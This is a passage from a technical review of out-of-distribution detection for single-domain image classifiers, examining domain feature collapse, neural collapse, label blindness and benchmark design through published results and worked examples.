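The softmax and energy scores have a more basic limitation. They depend on the logits, and if the final layer's weight vectors lie inside the class subspace, $z_\perp$ doesn't affect the logits at all. Let $\eta$ be the largest factor by which the final layer passes on anything from outside the subspace. For the energy score, after restoring a term that appears in the proof but not in the published statement, the bound is

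$$W_1\le\lVert W\rVert\,\varepsilon+2\eta\tau$$

When $\eta$ is close to zero, even a large domain shift outside the class subspace leaves the energy unchanged. A distance score computed on the same features could still detect the shift.

### Collapse and failure on eight datasets

Yang and colleagues measured collapse in a ResNet-50 trained on each of their eight datasets. They divide the effective rank by the number of training classes, so a value near 1 means the features span about as many directions as there are classes. They also report the within-class share of the total variance. FPR@95 in the table is the average over all the out-of-domain test sets. The number of images per class is their training-set size divided by the class count.

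| Dataset | Effective rank ÷ classes | Within-class share | Images per class | Accuracy | FPR@95, Mahalanobis | FPR@95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.86 | 0.9% | 7,775 | 99.7% | 12.7% | 70.7% |
| Fashion | 0.88 | 2.8% | 4,500 | 98.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% |
| Food | 0.97 | 2.0% | 750 | 52.9% | 52.2% | 62.9% |
| Tissue (kidney) | 1.06 | 7.2% | 21,612 | 78.9% | 3.7% | 79.2% |
| Yoga | 1.13 | 65.1% | 577 | 84.8% | 30.2% | 34.1% |
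| EuroSAT | 1.15 | 6.5% | 2,089 | 99.3% | 13.7% | 50.1% |
| Garbage | 13.2 | 77.2% | 385 | 90.0% | 14.5% | 35.0% |
| Rock | 61.6 | 89.5% | 249 | 66.5% | 46.5% | 70.6% |

Six datasets have ratios between 0.86 and 1.15, which the paper classes as severe collapse. Yoga is a borderline member of this group, because most of its variance is within classes but confined to a few directions. Garbage and Rock kept many more directions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the visual variety within the classes of these two datasets, which they treat as controls.

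Training length is another possible reason. Yoga, Garbage and Rock have the three highest within-class shares and are the three smallest datasets, with at most 2,310 training images each. Every network trained for 300 passes through its data in batches of 256, so the Rock network received about 1,500 weight updates and the Tissue network about 127,000. With the paper's learning rate, momentum and decay strength, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by at most about half on Rock but to nearly zero on Tissue. The Rock network may not have trained long enough to lose its unused directions.

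With the Mahalanobis distance, FPR@95 averages 19.8% over the six severely collapsed datasets and 30.5% over the two controls. If collapse caused the failures, the collapsed datasets should have the higher average. Rock has barely collapsed and has an FPR@95 of 46.5%, while Tissue and Colon have collapsed almost completely and have 3.7% and 12.7%. Among the six collapsed datasets, FPR@95 ranges from 3.7% to 52.2%, although their ratios are nearly the same.

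Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets and runs from −1 to 1. A higher ratio means less collapse, so if the account is right, the ratio should correlate negatively with FPR@95. The correlations are +0.43 for Mahalanobis, +0.52 for nearest neighbour, −0.07 for energy and +0.10 for softmax. For Mahalanobis, the correlation is also positive when the ratio is replaced with the effective rank itself (+0.48) or the within-class share (+0.26).

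The data don't support the idea that more collapse means worse detection, but eight datasets are too few to settle the question. With eight points, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 in absolute value to be statistically significant. The results also vary a lot with the choice of withheld classes, with a standard deviation over the five splits of 14 percentage points for Colon and 25 for Yoga. In addition, the paper's per-dataset Mahalanobis results average 22.5%, while its summary table gives 25.55%, an unexplained discrepancy.

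Other properties of the datasets fit the Mahalanobis results better. FPR@95 has a rank correlation of −0.57 with classification accuracy, −0.48 with training set size and −0.81 with the number of images per class. Only the last is significant, and it could be chance because several properties were tried, so it would need further testing to establish a cause.

One plausible mechanism is that a network with few examples per class can fit its training images closely but scatter new images of the same classes, which a distance score would then flag as unfamiliar. Food may be an example. Its within-class share is only 2.0%, but the network classifies just 52.9% of test images correctly, so many new food images must land far from the right cluster. Tissue fits this pattern less well, because its accuracy is only 78.9% and its FPR@95 is the lowest of all.

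The choice of out-of-domain images may matter too. Most of the out-of-domain test sets contain colour photographs or textures, which look more like pictures of food or rocks than like satellite tiles or stained cells. Each of the four datasets with a uniform imaging set-up has a lower Mahalanobis FPR@95 than any of the four photographic ones. The same four also have the most images per class, so these results can't separate the two explanations.

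The energy results fit the geometric account better in one respect. On Tissue, energy has an FPR@95 of 79.2% and Mahalanobis 3.7%, with the same network and images. The gap on Colon is almost as wide. The features on these two datasets contain enough information to detect most foreign images, but the logits don't preserve it. This matches the prediction that the final layer discards what lies outside the class subspace, but it contradicts the claim that distance scores fail for the same reason. Fashion is an exception even for energy, because collapse is severe there and yet the FPR@95 is only 15.8%.

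A comparison within each dataset gives stronger evidence that training on labels harms detection. Yang and colleagues also further trained DINOv2, whose frozen features detect foreign images almost perfectly, on the labels of each dataset. Average FPR@95 with Mahalanobis rose from 1.09% to 22.30%. They report that the effective rank fell during this training while FPR@95 tended to rise. Differences between datasets can't explain the change, since the network and its starting weights are the same.

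However, the damage varied widely between datasets. FPR@95 rose from 7.2% to 59.8% on Rock, from 1.7% to 47.6% on Yoga, from 0.7% to 37.3% on Food and from 0.1% to 29.4% on Garbage. It stayed below 0.4% on the two tissue datasets, Colon and Tissue, where a ResNet-50 collapses severely. Label training can therefore greatly weaken the detection of foreign images, but it did so mainly on the small or photographic collections.

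### How much signal remains outside the class subspace

The bounds require both ID and OOD inputs to have little energy outside the class subspace. But in nearly every split, OOD inputs had more energy there on average than ID inputs. Yang and colleagues count this as a confirmed prediction, since they expect the difference between ID and OOD inputs to lie outside the subspace.

The finding is compatible with the bounds if $\lVert z_\perp\rVert$ is tiny for both ID and OOD inputs. Whether a detector can use the surviving signal depends on the difference between the two relative to the variation among ID inputs. If $\lVert z_\perp\rVert$ is 0.01 for a typical ID input, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and 0.03 for a typical OOD input, the OOD input is ten standard deviations away. If the standard deviation is 0.02 instead, the two groups overlap heavily. The low Mahalanobis error on Tissue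 and Colon suggests that the signal is often usable on those datasets, although part of it could lie inside the class subspace.

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from similarly collapsed features but assumes that OOD inputs keep a fixed distance from ID inputs as the ID features contract. Under that assumption, a score divided by the standard deviation of ID scores separates the two groups perfectly in the limit. Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they assume the OOD energy shrinks as well.

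Peng and colleagues turned their analysis into a detector. It computes one nearest-neighbour distance inside the main directions of variation and another outside them, standardises each using its mean and standard deviation on ID data, and takes their weighted sum. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and handwritten digits as OOD inputs, the false-positive rate fell from 31.3% for the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance to 2.3% on the same network. The network's features therefore already contained a signal that the ordinary distance did not capture. CIFAR-100 is not a single-domain set, which suggests that this kind of masking is a general property of trained classifiers.

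The energy score had a false-positive rate of only 0.01% on the same digits, so the digits must also have differed from in-distribution images in ways that affected the logits. On ImageNet the new detector helped much less, lowering the average false-positive rate from 57.1% to 54.6%, and on textures it did worse than the ordinary distance.

### Neural collapse and its disputed effect

The low effective ranks are close to a pattern that Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and called neural collapse. It appears when training continues after a network already classifies its training images correctly, and it has four parts:

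1. Training images of the same class converge to a single feature vector.
2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the overall mean. The cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so three class means form an equilateral triangle.
3. The final layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
4. The classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

With equally frequent classes, complete collapse gives an effective rank of exactly $C-1$, which would be 5 for Colon and 6 for Fashion. The measured values are 5.19 and 6.18. Yang and colleagues call this geometry "catastrophic" for OOD detection because it leaves no ID variance outside the class subspace. But all four properties describe training images and don't determine where an OOD input lands in feature space. Several groups have found that collapse can help detection.

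Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, built a detector on it. If $c$ is the predicted class, neural collapse implies that a training image's feature vector, measured from the overall mean, points along $w_c$. Liu and Qin expected new ID images to show the same tendency and OOD images to show it less. They also expected OOD features to be shorter, because training never pushes them outwards. With a higher score again meaning a less familiar input, their score is

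$$S_{\text{NCI}}=-\frac{w_c^\top(z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert}-\alpha\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The detector works even if the network doesn't reach full collapse. Its average AUROC was 90.5% with CIFAR-10 as the training set and 88.6% with ImageNet, against 89.8% and 81.6% for softmax. It had the highest average across the two benchmarks of the detectors compared, though it was not the best on either.

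Both terms can reflect differences inside the class subspace, such as a feature vector that points between two classes or lies close to the overall mean. The bounds of Yang and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is small, which excludes such inputs. The detector's success is therefore consistent with the bounds, but it suggests that their assumption often fails on the usual benchmarks. On the eight single-domain datasets, the same detector had an average FPR@95 of 44.8%, better than softmax and energy but much worse than Mahalanobis.

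Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tested the effect of collapse more directly. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and used the energy score to detect images from eight other collections, including flowers, birds and aircraft. Across the layers of one network, VGG17, the correlation between stronger collapse and better detection was 0.77.

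They then designed a network with less collapse in its main body and more in an added block near the output. They measured detection error as FPR95 in the older sense, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. In VGG17, the error was 65.1% for the added block and 87.6% for the main body. This comparison mixes collapse with depth, since the block comes later in the network. A cleaner test kept the design fixed and changed only whether the block's weights were trainable. Frozen weights that impose the symmetric arrangement produced stronger collapse and an error of 65.1%, compared with 74.0% for trainable weights.

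Their results are not entirely consistent. In a small vision transformer, the new design reduced the error from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the features of each class were slightly less concentrated than in the ordinary network. In VGG17, an extra loss that keeps the main body's features spread out lowered the error of the collapsed block from 67.5% to 65.1%. The best arrangement in these experiments therefore combined varied features in the earlier layers with tightly clustered classes at the end. Such a network could still lose domain information in its last layers, but its earlier layers would hold more of it.

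Tightly clustered ID features help detection when OOD features lie elsewhere. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined a CIFAR-10 network that had already learned to give uncertain predictions on a separate collection of OOD images. Its features for photographed house numbers still lay almost in the same subspace as the ID features. Adding a loss that pushes OOD features towards right angles with the class weight vectors improved detection, and adding another that strengthens the collapse of ID features improved it further. The method needs OOD images during training to separate OOD features from ID features.

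These findings and those of Yang and colleagues largely concern different problems. Harun and colleagues mostly tested a network trained on varied photographs on new kinds of objects in photographs, while the Rochester account concerns images from a foreign domain and a network trained on only one. Collapse could make new objects easier to detect and foreign domains harder to detect. But the blanket claim that neural collapse is catastrophic for OOD detection conflicts with the evidence.

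The two sides cite the same earlier study, by Haas and colleagues, for opposite conclusions. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that features close to neural collapse harm detection. According to Harun and colleagues, it found that scaling features to length one induces collapse and improves detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) describes the study as Harun and colleagues do, but in its own CIFAR-10 experiment, adding a loss that pulls features towards their class centres slightly lowered average AUROC, from 94.8% to 93.7%. This is weak evidence, because the last stage of the detector had trained on some house-number images and house numbers were also one of the three test sets.

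The closest thing to a test on single-domain data is the 2026 Rochester paper's comparison of ordinary training with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. Average Mahalanobis FPR@95 was 32.0% with contrastive learning and 25.6% with ordinary training. The contrastive network did better on three of the datasets, with 0.02% on Tissue, 4.1% on Colon and 6.1% on Garbage, but far worse on Food (89.9%) and Yoga (75.1%). The two networks also differed in learning rate and length of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tighter classes, but the results show no consistent effect across domains.

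## How shared features hide new classes inside the domain

Frozen DINOv2 features fail in the opposite way to a classifier trained on labels. Using the nearest-neighbour score on these features, Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 an average FPR@95 of 0.9% on out-of-domain images and 79.7% on withheld classes. These averages cover ten single-domain datasets and exclude Rock. (Averaging the individual dataset results gives 0.8% and 79.0%.) Butterfly species and playing cards were the most extreme cases. The AUROCs for out-of-domain images were 99.9% and 98.8%, respectively, but for withheld classes the AUROC was 53% on both datasets, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

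The paper's explanation is that frozen features hold plenty of information about the domain but too little about its classes. They do hold some class information, because detection with these features had an AUROC of 73.0% for unseen colon tissue and 81.4% for unseen leaf diseases. The group's 2026 paper is therefore wrong to go further and state that self-supervised features carry no class-discriminative structure.

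### Why a new class can look familiar

Variation that has little to do with the classes, such as the shade of the stain or the sharpness of the focus, hides a new tissue type from a distance score. A feature with the same value for every tissue slide neither hides the new type nor helps detect it, because it adds nothing to the distance between two slides.

Suppose features vary independently in 100 directions, with a variance of one in each, and a new tissue type differs from the nearest known type by 3 units in a single direction. The score is the squared distance from the class mean. Tiles of the known type score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, and tiles of the new type average 109, so the AUROC is only about 67%. A score that used only the relevant direction would have an AUROC of about 97% on the same features. Poor detection can therefore mean either that the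 features lack the class information or that variation in the other directions obscures it in the score.

One way to test the first possibility is to train the same network on labels and see whether it detects new classes better. When the Rochester group did this with DINOv2, the average in-domain FPR@95 of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. The table gives in-domain FPR@95, in per cent, for eight datasets, with the first column of results from the 2025 paper and the other two from the 2026 paper.

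| Dataset | Frozen, nearest neighbour | Frozen, Mahalanobis | Trained on labels, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 67.4 | 100.0 | 31.0 |
| EuroSAT | 69.1 | 65.1 | 31.7 |
| Fashion | 65.6 | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| Food | 80.0 | 89.3 | 73.3 |
| Garbage | 87.2 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Rock | 91.9 | 87.1 | 84.2 |
| Tissue (kidney) | 89.3 | 88.8 | 87.0 |
| Yoga | 83.7 | 80.4 | 80.2 |

Training on labels greatly improved the nearest-neighbour result on Colon and EuroSAT. On the other six datasets the result improved by at most eight points, and on Fashion it got slightly worse. A lack of class information in the frozen features may well explain the poor detection on Colon and EuroSAT. It explains the other results less well, because new classes in those datasets remained hard to detect after training on labels. On kidney tissue, the results with and without label training were both close to the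 95% expected from guessing.

Concatenating the frozen and label-trained feature vectors produces a single representation that contains both domain and class information. Yang and colleagues also argue that a single representation trained on one domain can't maximise both, which is therefore wrong as a general limit. Such a representation is, however, difficult to train and score.

### The odd result on colon tissue

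On Colon, the choice of score seems to matter a great deal. The nearest-neighbour score on frozen features had an FPR@95 of 67.4% and an AUROC of 73.0%. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 100% and an AUROC of 28.6%, far below chance, so it usually gave a tile of unseen tissue a more familiar score than a tile of known tissue. A reversed sign in the code is an unlikely cause, because the same score detected foreign images with an FPR@95 of only 0.35%.

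If both scores used the same features, the contrast shows that the features hold some class information and that the Mahalanobis distance uses it poorly. Differences in scatter could cause this. The small DINOv2 model outputs 384 numbers per image, and the Mahalanobis distance rescales them so that the average known tile has a squared distance of about 384 from its class mean. If the tiles of a new tissue have only half the variance in every direction, their scatter contributes about 192. On average, they will then look more familiar than known tissue unless the squared distance between their own mean and the nearest class mean exceeds 192. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that all classes have the same scatter, so it is less prone to this problem.

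However, it isn't clear that the features were the same. Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the Mahalanobis baseline as a score on plain frozen DINOv2 features, both in the main text and above the detailed results. But they explain the Colon failure in terms of "class-suppressed teacher residuals", the features left after a projection removes the differences between the known class means. If that projection was in use, the contrast reflects different features as well as different scores.

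On the other seven datasets, the Mahalanobis distance was within ten points of the nearest-neighbour score and better on six. These results are inconclusive on this question, because removing the directions that separate known classes may not remove those that identify a new one. An FPR@95 of exactly 100% in all five splits is also strange, and could be an evaluation error. The other seven datasets are better evidence, and they suggest that switching between these two scores does little to reveal new classes.

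### Label blindness

Eight months before the paper on domain feature collapse, three members of the same group published a theorem about the reverse failure. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider networks that learn without human-annotated class labels by training on a surrogate task. In SimCLR, for example, the network has to recognise two altered copies of one picture among copies of other pictures. In rotation prediction, it has to work out how far a picture is rotated.

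Suppose that an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The surrogate target $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, and the class label $y_2$ depends only on $x_2$. The theorem states that any representation $z$ which is sufficient for $y_1$ and minimises $I(x;z)-\beta I(z;y_1)$ satisfies

$$I(x_2;z)=0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad I(y_2;z)=0$$

The later proof of domain feature collapse repeats this one almost line by line, with domain features in the place of $x_2$.

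Selecting training images by class label means selecting by $x_2$. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, this doesn't change the distribution of $x_1$, so the surrogate task is the same whichever classes the developer treats as known. For example, if identity and expression are independent in a set of face photographs and the surrogate task requires only identity, a network trained on the happy faces learns to represent only identity. A sad face then produces the same representation as a happy face of the same person, so no score computed from that representation can distinguish them.

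The last step has the same gap as the theorem on domain features, because a network that ignores differences among happy expressions could still respond to a sad one. The paper's "guaranteed failure" therefore requires the extra assumption that the network still ignores $x_2$ outside the training classes.

Exact independence is also rare. In SimCLR, a facial expression can help tell one photograph from another, so the surrogate target isn't independent of it. The paper covers such cases with Fano's inequality and calls this approximate label blindness. A network may also solve the task through easier features and make little use of the expression. In one heatmap from the paper, for example, a SimCLR network responds only weakly to the eyebrows and mouth.

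The paper also proves that a finite random sample can miss a class, and presents this as proof that overlap between known and unknown inputs is unavoidable. If one class makes up 1% of cases, a sample of 300 images misses it about 5% of the time. The proof doesn't address whether images of the missing class look like those of the known classes. The paper's practical argument, that a collection of disease images made today contains no future diseases, is stronger.

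Yang, Yu and Desell withheld a quarter of the classes in each of three datasets and repeated each test with three random choices of withheld classes. The labelled and self-supervised networks were ResNet-50s using images of 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, softmax | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
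| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbour | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion model | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

One detector uses a diffusion model to fill in masked parts of an image, then measures how far the result differs from the original. CLIPN builds on a model trained on captioned images and needs only the names of the known classes.

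The methods that learned without labels or captions were close to chance on faces and cars. The same SimCLR features with the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of at least 98% when the OOD inputs were CIFAR-10 pictures, so testing only with images from outside the domain would have hidden the problem. CLIPN did best on cars and food but failed on faces. The authors attribute this to its training data, where captions often give the make of a car, but a picture captioned "angry" might show a fist instead of a face.

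These results fit label blindness, but weak features in general could produce the same pattern. The car dataset has only 8,144 training images, few for SimCLR, and the car models are hard to tell apart at such a low resolution. Training a classifier for the withheld classes on the SimCLR features would have made the experiment more conclusive. High accuracy would have shown that the features contained the class information and that the distance scores failed to use it.

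Even the network trained with labels had an FPR@95 between 81% and 89% on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, whose classes look less alike, the gap between training with labels and SimCLR was smaller, with an AUROC of 85.3% for labels and 77.6% for SimCLR. Ignoring labels therefore hurts a detector less when the surrogate task happens to require the features that distinguish the classes.

### Subtracting what the classes share

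If shared features hide the class signal, a detector could try to subtract their contribution. Jie Ren and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for generative models, which learn a probability $p(x)$ for whole images. Such models often give foreign images a higher probability than the training images. For example, a picture of a shoe on a black background is mostly background, but a picture of a digit has even more black pixels. Black pixels are easy to predict, so a model trained on the shoes can give the digit a higher probability.

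Ren and colleagues split the image into a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$ and assume that they are independent, so that $p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They train a second model, $p_0$, on images in which random values replace some of the pixels. The noise destroys most of the shapes but leaves the general statistics of the background. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio:

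$$S_{\text{LR}}=-\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\approx-\log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}$$

With clothing pictures as the training set and digits as OOD inputs, the AUROC rose from about 9% to about 99%. Detecting new classes inside one domain was harder. For DNA sequences from unseen types of bacteria, the AUROC rose only from about 63% to about 76%. The method also depends on the amount of noise. If there is too little, the background model still describes the shapes, so the ratio cancels them along with the background, while too much noise prevents the model from describing the background.

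In 2021 Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to the Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, with the overall mean $\mu$ and the total covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtract the distance to it:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}=\min_c\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right]-(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Here is an example with two known tissue types and two features. The first feature separates the types, with means of 3 and −3. The second, the amount of stain, has a mean of 0 for both types. Within each type, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Over all tiles, the first feature has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 because the type means differ, while the variance of the stain is still 1.

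| Image | Class feature | Stain feature | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known tile | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Known tile with unusual stain | 3 | 4 | 16 | −0.9 |
| New tissue type | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Digit | 3 | 20 | 400 | −0.9 |

The ordinary distance ranks the unusually stained tile as less familiar than the new tissue. Relative Mahalanobis corrects this because it subtracts one distance from another, and the stain adds 16 to both. But the subtraction also removes the effect of the digit's stain value, so the digit looks like a typical tile.

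The cancellation is general because $\Sigma_0$ differs from $\Sigma$ only by the between-class part. If the features are rescaled so that the within-class variance is one in every direction, the two distances differ only in the directions that separate the class means, of which there are at most $C-1$. For a colon classifier with six known types, relative Mahalanobis therefore depends on at most five numbers per image. It ignores the remaining directions, which are where the signal of a foreign domain should appear according to the geometric account.

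The drawback may be smaller in practice than in the example. In the OpenOOD tests of Zhang and colleagues, which used ImageNet as the training set, relative Mahalanobis raised the AUROC from 55.4% to 77.0% on similar-looking new classes and from about 74% to about 86% on more distant images. Those distant images must have moved the features in class directions as well. ImageNet isn't a single-domain set, though, and neither Rochester paper tests the method, so its effect on a classifier such as Colon's is unknown.

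### Dropping features that vary with the environment

Stylist removes features outright. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, start from pretrained features and training images from several environments, such as continents or styles of drawing. They treat any change of environment as irrelevant and want the detector to react only to new classes. For each feature $i$, they compare its distribution $p_a(f_i)$ in environment $a$ with its distribution in every other environment and average the Wasserstein distances:

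$$s_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\neq b}\,W_1\big(p_a(f_i),\,p_b(f_i)\big)$$

They then drop the features with the highest $s_i$ and run an ordinary detector on the rest.

The plain nearest-neighbour score improved most on a synthetic dataset in which the authors had deliberately tied objects to backgrounds, where its AUROC rose from 79.8% to 85.1%. On satellite images of buildings, with four continents for training and Australia for testing, it rose from 59.0% to 60.3%. A version of the score with normalised features rose from 41.9% to 49.9% on the same images, which is still no better than guessing. On a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the nearest-neighbour result hardly changed, at 50.6% and 50.8%. These figures use whichever share of kept features gave the best result, so they are somewhat optimistic, although the authors found that choosing the share on familiar environments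 made little difference.

Dropping features hurts detection when the mix of classes differs between environments. Suppose a feature is 1 for tumour tissue and 0 otherwise, and tumours make up 30% of the tiles from one hospital and 70% from another, so the distance between the feature's two distributions is 0.4. If the distance for a stain feature is only 0.2, Stylist drops the tumour feature first. Resampling the images to equalise the classes can prevent this, but it requires class labels, which Stylist otherwise doesn't need. In the Stylist paper's datasets, the mix varied little and resampling raised the AUROC by less than one point.

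Stylist may also make foreign images harder to detect. The amount of stain varies between hospitals, so the method may drop features that measure it, even though they help distinguish a tissue slide from an image of a digit. It would keep a feature that has the same value for stained tissue from every hospital, because that feature would score zero. The method also needs data from at least two environments, which a training set from one scanner and one laboratory doesn't provide.

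### Missing familiarity and the wrong question

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer propose a different account of how new classes are detected: scores based on logits succeed because an OOD image lacks the features the network learned, which makes its logits small, and not because the network detects anything new. Detection should then fail whenever something new appears alongside something familiar, as in a photograph of a known and an unknown object. It could fail in the same way on an unseen tissue type, whose tiles may contain many of the cells and fibres found in known types.

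The hypothesis may also explain why the energy score on Colon had an FPR@95 of 3.1% on chest X-rays but 98.5% on photographs of textures. Tissue types differ largely in texture, so a photograph of fabric or bark may activate the learned features more strongly than a smooth grey X-ray does. No one has tested this on the colon classifier. If it is correct, the energy score fails on textures because they resemble the class features too closely, and the loss of domain features is only part of the explanation.

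Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but distance scores measure only whether its features are far from the training features, and logit scores measure only whether the classifier is unsure which known label fits. Learning to tell cars from trucks doesn't require a classifier to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck. When they trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

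Li and colleagues also measured how much of the error comes from missing information and how much from irrelevant features. They tested four ImageNet-trained networks on three OOD collections. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a linear classifier on examples of both ID and OOD features to tell them apart. Even this "oracle" couldn't fully separate the harder collections from the ID data, and they call the remaining error irreducible.

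They then gave the Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage by computing the main directions of variation from ID and OOD features together and keeping whichever number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. In the vision transformers it nearly closed the gap to the oracle, so the features there contained most of the necessary information, but irrelevant directions masked it. Directions chosen for one OOD collection worsened detection of the other two. According to the paper, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM also have this problem because they determine which directions matter from ID data alone.

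The word "irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle uses only a flat boundary. If the known classes surround a new one in feature space, no flat boundary can separate them, but a nearest-neighbour score could. This arrangement is plausible for networks trained on labels, because their OOD features often lie near the overall mean. The oracle's error is therefore a limit only for linear detectors, not for every detector that uses the features.

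A score can also work well while measuring something other than what the developer wants to know. On Colon, a ResNet-50 trained only to separate six tissue types detected the withheld types with an AUROC of 89.4% under the nearest-neighbour score, against 73.0% for the frozen features. Its training did not reward learning about the withheld types, but the features that separate known tissues evidently separated many unknown ones too. On kidney tissue the same procedure gave 59.2%. The objection of Li and colleagues explains why the Colon result isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't let us predict which datasets will give similar results and which will resemble kidney tissue.

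## Benchmarks that separate new classes from new domains

Frozen DINOv2 features would rank first on a benchmark made only of images from other domains, but near the bottom on one made only of withheld classes. Measuring failures on both new domains and new classes requires two groups of OOD inputs, with separate results for each. The Rochester group built Domain Bench this way and found both kinds of failure. However, published results for CIFAR and ImageNet are often just as bad on images from other domains, so the benchmark doesn't show that training on a single domain causes the problem.

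### The adjacent OOD test

For new classes, Domain Bench uses a design that Yang, Yu and Desell introduced as adjacent OOD detection:

1. Choose at random which classes to withhold.
2. Train a new network on the remaining classes only.
3. Fit the detector on the training images of those remaining classes.
4. Score test images of the known and the withheld classes, and compute FPR@95 and AUROC.
5. Repeat with other random choices and average the results.

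Domain Bench withholds a third of the classes instead of a quarter, and makes five random choices instead of three.

The choice is random because the paper's theorem on label blindness implies that a label-blind network should do poorly on average over many choices. Such a network could still do well on a single hand-picked choice.

Most benchmarks instead divide OOD inputs into far and near. Far OOD inputs differ from the training images in both style and content, such as digits shown to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Near OOD inputs have a similar style but show other classes. CIFAR-100 is a common example for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Yang, Yu and Desell argue that even near OOD images overlap too little with the training data. In their facial expression test, the same person can appear with a known expression and with one withheld from training.

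Splitting one dataset by class predates the work of Yang, Yu and Desell, who describe this task as new. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers in open-set recognition, a field with essentially the same goal as OOD detection, have often trained models on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on the other four. Yang, Yu and Desell mainly added the use of datasets whose classes look alike and a theoretical reason for random splits.

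In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues avoid withholding some of a dataset's classes from training because this leaves fewer classes and makes the problem less realistic. They prefer to use a second dataset from the same source, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are both subsets of one larger image collection. Narrow domains may not have a second dataset. A developer with nine labelled tissue types and no other collection can only withhold some of the nine.

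### Domain Bench and its unfiltered results

Domain Bench contains 11 single-domain datasets, including the eight in the group's 2026 paper. The other three cover butterfly species (75 classes but only 2,786 images), playing cards (53 classes) and leaf diseases (38 classes). The smallest dataset is Rock, with just over 2,000 images, and the largest is kidney tissue, with more than 200,000.

Every network is tested on the same eight datasets of out-of-domain images: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes) and chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues added the X-rays and took the other seven datasets from OpenOOD.

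They trained three networks on each split. The first is a ResNet-50 initialized with ImageNet weights and trained on labels for 300 passes through the data. The second is the small DINOv2 model, trained on labels for 75 passes. The third is a ResNet-50 trained from scratch for 500 passes with supervised contrastive learning. This third network has no final classification layer and therefore no logits. The table gives average FPR@95 in per cent, first for withheld classes and then for foreign images.

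| Score | ResNet-50, labels | DINOv2, labels | ResNet-50, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 61.8 / 38.9 | 65.4 / 43.0 | – |
| Energy | 65.3 / 41.4 | 65.0 / 37.3 | – |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 / 16.2 | 62.5 / 18.5 | 62.3 / 34.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4 / 25.8 | 61.9 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 32.9 |
| ReAct | 71.9 / 47.7 | 64.2 / 36.4 | – |

These averages leave out Rock, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier because its varied images disrupt their domain filter. That reason applies to the filtered results but not to the scores in this table, which use no filter. Including Rock would raise the first four out-of-domain averages for the label-trained ResNet-50 by about three points each.

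In every cell, withheld classes are harder to detect than foreign images, although Yang and colleagues present failure to detect foreign images as the catastrophic error. The choice of score matters much more for foreign images, where the ResNet-50 results range from 16.2% to 47.7%.

The paper gives results for six unfiltered scores on each of six highlighted datasets. In four of these 36 cases the order reversed, with the ResNet-50 doing worse on foreign images than on withheld classes: energy and ReAct on Colon, and softmax and energy on EuroSAT. None of these is a distance score. The reversals are the clearest examples of the failure named in the paper's title, since a person would spot a photograph among satellite tiles more easily than a new type of land use.

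### Are single-domain classifiers worse at detecting foreign images?

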